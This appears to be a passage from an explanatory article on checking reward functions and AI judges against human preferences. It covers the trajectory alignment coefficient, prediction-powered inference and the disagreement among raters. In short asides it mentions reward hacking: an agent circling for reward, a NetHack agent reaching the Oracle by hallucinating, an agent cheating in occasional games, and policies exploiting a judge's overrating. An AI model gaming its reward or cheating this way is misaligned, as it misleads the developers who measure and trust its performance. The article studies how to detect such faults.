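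A yes-or-no judge produces many ties. If it approves two of the five negotiations and rejects three, it separates only six of the ten pairs. Even if it gets all six right by approving the new hire's two favourites, the coefficient is 6/√(10 × 6), or about 0.77. The lower score reflects a weakness in the judge, which can't show the agent which of the two approved negotiations was better.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, however much is at stake. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a driving reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks the other five correctly, which gives a coefficient of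 0.67. A reward whose only error in six pairs was to reverse two almost equally good trips would score the same, so it is worth checking which pairs are wrong as well as how many.

### Why the coefficient needs no true reward

Adam Gleave and colleagues in 2021, and Blake Wulfe and colleagues in 2022, proposed ways to measure the distance between two reward functions. To show that a reward is good this way, a developer needs a correct reward to compare it with. Developers can have one when testing in a simulator, but nobody has one for "versatile". A method that Bradley Knox and James MacGlashan described in 2024 needs no true reward, but it detects only whether a reward conflicts with a person's preferences, not how badly.

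Developers can also check a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. This is slow, and a developer who keeps adjusting the reward until one agent behaves well may end up with a reward that works only with that agent's learning algorithm. The coefficient avoids both problems by comparing the reward with a person's ranking of existing trajectories. People can provide this ranking even if they can't write a reward.

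A good measure should also give the same score to rewards that express the same objective. Developers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, and potential-based shaping is a way of doing so that leaves the best policy unchanged. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as a higher number the closer a bicycle is to its goal. The reward at each step then increases by

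γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With such a hint, the 1998 bicycle agent would have gained nothing by riding in circles, because it would have lost as much reward turning away from the goal as it gained turning back.

Over a whole trajectory, these additions almost entirely cancel. In the discounted total, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. If the trajectory continues forever, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Trajectories with the same starting state therefore all shift by the same amount, so their order and the coefficient stay the same.

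Shaping can change the order of two trajectories that start in different states. For example, if their totals are 5 and 4 and their starting states have potentials of 3 and 0, their totals after shaping are 2 and 4. People should therefore compare trajectories that start in the same state. In a recording that stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) also remains, so the cancellation is only approximate for short clips.

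### Eleven practitioners and an expert who was a formula

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience of reinforcement learning. They used a game in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

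The researchers told participants they would be working with a domain expert, and showed them the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories along with videos. Participants then chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences. They made some choices from the reward functions alone, some with the coefficient for each reward function, and some with the coefficient and a chart comparing the rankings.

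| | Rewards alone | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Perceived workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time taken | 661 s | 334 s | 393 s |

The paper summarises these results as a 41 percent increase in success and a 1.5-fold reduction in workload. Nine of the 11 participants preferred having the coefficient to seeing the reward functions alone. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and they exclude the time a real expert would need to rank the trajectories.

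Each reward was a list of four weights, and it was hard to foresee their effects by reading them. In one pair, the lists differed in only one weight, which was 0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Agents trained on the first avoided hunger for about 32 steps per game, while agents trained on the second avoided it for about 1 step. Still, three participants chose correctly every time without help.

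The domain expert was a formula that ranked the 12 trajectories by the number of steps without hunger. The researchers also used that number to decide which reward was better, training agents on both and comparing how well they avoided hunger. So the coefficient that helped participants was based on the same measure used to mark their answers. The study is good evidence that practitioners find the coefficient easier to use than lists of weights, and that in this game it helps them pick rewards that train better agents. It doesn't test whether a real person's ranking, with its hesitations and inconsistencies, would work as well.

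### How many judgements the coefficient needs

Muslimani and colleagues also checked whether 12 trajectories are enough. They calculated coefficients for 54 reward functions from small sets of trajectories and compared these with coefficients from a set of 1,200. The average Kendall's τ correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12, 0.93 for sets of 25 and 0.98 for sets of 100. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.83 means that coefficients from the small and large sets ranked a pair of reward functions in the same order about 91 percent of the time.

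Ranking 12 trajectories takes little effort and yields 66 pairs. But the same formula supplied these rankings, so they contained no human inconsistency. The researchers also took equal numbers of trajectories from poor, middling and good play, which makes it easier to tell a good reward from a bad one. Comparing two rewards of similar quality, or relying on a person who is unsure, would require more trajectories.

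In each round, the Gran Turismo system described earlier used the coefficient to discard five of ten reward programs before training. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used a version without ties and compared average rewards per step, because their clips varied in length. To test this filter, they pooled all 400 preferences from their ten main runs and drew random sets of various sizes. They then measured how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the agent that the AI judge preferred.

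The coefficient needed about 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing. Each run collected only 40, ten per round, and the last ten arrived after the filter's final use, so the filter never had more than 30. Even 100 may be too few, because the preferences used to calculate the coefficients were also among those the researchers tried to predict.

All 400 preferences came from the AI judge. A coefficient based on them measures how well a reward written by one OpenAI model matches the choices of another. That could save training time, but checking the reward against what people want would require a person to make the comparisons. At a minute each, 100 comparisons would take under two hours, which is feasible for someone who cares about the result. Repeating this for every user of a product would be much harder.

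### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

After training, a developer may want to know how often people would prefer the new policy's responses to the old one's. An AI judge can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but it may systematically favour one policy. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate that bias and subtract it.

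Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs and prefers the new policy in 62 percent. People also label 400 other pairs, drawn at random from the same policies' responses. On those 400, the judge prefers the new policy in 61 percent and people prefer it in 55 percent. The judge is too generous to the new policy by 6 points, so the corrected win rate is

62 − (61 − 55) = 56 percent

Without the correction, the developer would report a win rate of 62 percent with a margin of error of only one point. That margin accounts for chance variation in which pairs the judge saw, but not for the judge's bias.

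The correction has a margin of error of its own, which depends on how often the judge and people disagree. In this example they disagree on 104 of the 400 pairs, or 26 percent:

| | People prefer new policy | People prefer old policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new policy | 180 | 64 | 244 |
| Judge prefers old policy | 40 | 116 | 156 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which amounts to

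p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n

Here p is the judge's win rate for the new policy, N is the number of pairs with only AI labels, n is the number with human labels, d is the rate of disagreement, and b is the judge's bias. With the numbers above, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.00064, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 human-labelled pairs. The 95 percent interval is 56 percent plus or minus 5.05 points.

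The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 55 percent, plus or minus 4.9 points, so adding 10,000 AI labels has made the estimate slightly less precise. The correction gives the AI labels as much weight as if the judge were almost always right, which is too much for a judge that disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs.

### How many human labels an AI judge can save

A later version of the method, called PPI++, lets the developer choose how much to rely on the judge:

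estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the AI-only pairs − judge's rate on the human-labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the 56 percent above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.46, which gives 55.5 percent with an interval of plus or minus 4.3 points. Without the judge, the developer would have needed about 509 human labels for the same precision. Even with unlimited AI labels, the 400 human labels would only be as precise as about 515 human labels alone.

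Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the human labels sets this ceiling. With unlimited AI labels and the best weighting, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example ρ is 0.47, which gives 1.29. A correlation of 0.71 would double the value of the human labels, and one of 0.9 would multiply it by about five.

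Dorner and colleagues also prove that if the judge is no more accurate at a task than the model it is assessing, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. This is a particular problem for AI feedback, because the judge is often the same model that training started from, and a successful policy may end up better than its judge.

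A high agreement rate also doesn't guarantee that AI labels will greatly reduce the need for human ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compares real human preferences with labels from GPT-5.2, which matched 68 percent of them. People preferred one much older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, in about 76 percent of its 5,360 comparisons. A judge that always picked that model would have agreed with people on about 76 percent of those comparisons. But it wouldn't have reduced the need for human labels, because it would give the same answer whichever model people preferred.

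The agreement rate also doesn't measure how biased a judge is. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people at rate r can overstate or understate a win rate by as much as 1 − r. The judge in the worked example agreed on 74 percent of pairs but was off by only 6 points, because most of its errors cancelled out. If all 104 disagreements had favoured the new policy, the judge would have been off by 26 points.

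Such errors can even reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and model B gets those 80 and 15 more. If the judge grades the models against its own answers, it marks every extra correct answer wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the models correctly answer every question the judge does. A few human labels for each model would expose the problem.

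Later work extends the correction but does not remove the limit. Chen and colleagues compare it with an older approach from medical testing, which estimates how often the judge correctly identifies wins and losses, then uses those rates to calculate the true win rate. In the worked example, the judge correctly identifies 180 of 220 wins and 116 of 180 losses, giving an estimate of 57 percent with an interval of about 9 points either way. Chen and colleagues prove that the standard prediction-powered correction is always more precise than this approach in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels, the optimally weighted version is as precise as any method that makes no further assumptions. A developer who wants a narrower interval therefore needs a better judge, more human labels or additional information.

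*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds such information by placing limits on how bad the judge can be. This helps if the limits are right, but someone has to justify them. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference to rank models on difficult exam questions with labels for only 5 percent of the data. Its rankings correlated with the true ones at just under 0.8 on two of the benchmarks, and its uncertainty intervals contained the truth about 89 to 95 percent of the time. These figures may not carry over to matters of taste, because the labels were correct answers to exam questions. The paper also offers a Bayesian method for cases with no trusted labels, but its results depend on what the researcher assumes about the judge.

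All these methods correct an average, so the developer learns that people prefer the new policy in about 56 percent of cases, but not which of the judge's other verdicts were wrong. The policy has already trained on those verdicts. Liu and colleagues mention work from 2026 that combines many biased AI labels with a few human ones during training, with mathematical guarantees of recovering human preferences under certain assumptions.

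### Human labels have to come from the trained policy

The correction works only if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the behaviour the developer wants to assess. Labels from before training are unsuitable because training changes the judge's bias. Suppose the judge overrated the policy's responses by only 1 point before training. Applying that correction to the new policy would give 62 − 1 = 61 percent, while the fresh labels give 56.

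The bias tends to grow because, as in the overoptimisation experiments, training favours responses that the reward scores too highly. A judge's accuracy on earlier responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

The trajectory alignment coefficient has the same weakness. A NetHack player who ranked games recorded before training could not have objected to an agent that reached the Oracle by hallucinating, because no agent had done so yet. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that show clearly different kinds of behaviour, since a narrow set can miss faults elsewhere. This helps, but the set still can't include a trick that no agent has discovered. A developer can use the coefficient to reject bad rewards before training, then ask for a new ranking that includes the trained agent's behaviour.

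Even then, a small sample can miss an occasional fault, as in the ten-user negotiation study. If the agent cheats in one game in ten, a random set of 12 games will contain no cheating 28 percent of the time. People could also watch more games without ranking them, which would take little extra effort.

The developer also shouldn't let people label only the clearest or most difficult pairs, because the standard correction assumes that a pair's chance of receiving a human label doesn't depend on its content or on earlier labels. Developers often have good reasons to violate this assumption, such as wanting more human comparisons between models that seem close. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier results influence which models people compare next.

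Using the same labels to choose a policy and to estimate its win rate creates another bias. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a policy and collects 400 new human labels for each. With the weighted correction, each win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. The version with the highest measured win rate will, on average, appear about 4 points better than it is, purely by chance. An estimate from a new set of labels for that version would not have this bias.

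A project that checks its policy with 400 new human labels after each of ten rounds of training needs 4,000 labels in total. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands, so AI feedback can be much cheaper even with these checks.

### Deciding whose judgement counts

Suppose half of the 400 human labels came from beginners, who preferred the new policy 65 percent of the time, and half from experts, who preferred it 45 percent of the time. The 55 percent average describes neither group. A developer who serves beginners should probably release the new policy, and one who serves experts should keep the old one. As with the readers who wanted short or detailed summaries, collecting more labels would not resolve the disagreement. Liu and colleagues regard choosing a target as the central difficulty when people's preferences differ, since a developer could aim for an average, a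 particular group, each individual or a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes.

Combining people's rankings can produce preferences that no reward could satisfy. For example, one person might prefer trajectory A to B to C, another B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward gives each trajectory a single total, so it can match at most two of these three majority preferences, for a coefficient of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A low coefficient would then reflect disagreement among people instead of a faulty reward. Muslimani and colleagues assume that the person's preferences form a consistent order, and they leave projects with several experts to future work.

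Researchers usually settle disagreement among raters by majority vote and treat the winning answer as correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. If six of ten people call a reply tactful and four do not, the recorded answer is "tactful", just as if all ten had agreed. A rater who thinks either answer is reasonable must still pick one, and people and AI judges may make that choice in different ways.

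Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences with five AI judges that rated online comments for toxicity. The existing human raters had to give a single answer, so nobody knew how many of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have considered it reasonable. The researchers tried several assumptions about that share and measured, for each one, how often a judge would agree with people on whether to allow or remove a comment. The table shows the results for two of the judges.

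| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first in every row under the usual comparison with majority votes. But if the share is 30 percent, as the researchers assumed, its decisions match people's 34 percent less often, in relative terms, than Mistral Small's do. The paper's headline result depends on this assumption. The researchers support it by noting that the corresponding share in the judges' own answers was 32 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 44 percent for Mistral Small. For the other three judges, however, it was between 4 and 11 percent. The table is a good reason to ask people which answers they would accept, but it doesn't establish which judge was better.

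Guerdan and colleagues conclude that their results also cast doubt on prediction-powered inference, because it treats each human label as the correct answer. For a win rate, whether this criticism applies depends on what the developer wants to know. A single forced answer per pair is the right data for estimating how often a randomly chosen user would pick the new policy when made to choose. But forced answers can be badly misleading about how often the new policy's response is acceptable. In the toxicity data, the estimated share of toxic comments doubled under the assumption that just 5 percent of those who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label.

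A simple remedy is to let raters choose an answer such as "both are reasonable". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change they tried.

The best way to use 400 ratings therefore depends on their purpose. For estimating an average win rate, 400 pairs rated once each are better, because a new pair adds more information than another rating of an old one. For testing whether a judge recognises where people disagree, about 133 pairs with three ratings each would be more useful. If the objective belongs to one person, as with the new hire's idea of versatile bargaining, other people's ratings can't replace hers, and she might well rank 12 negotiations but is unlikely to label 400.
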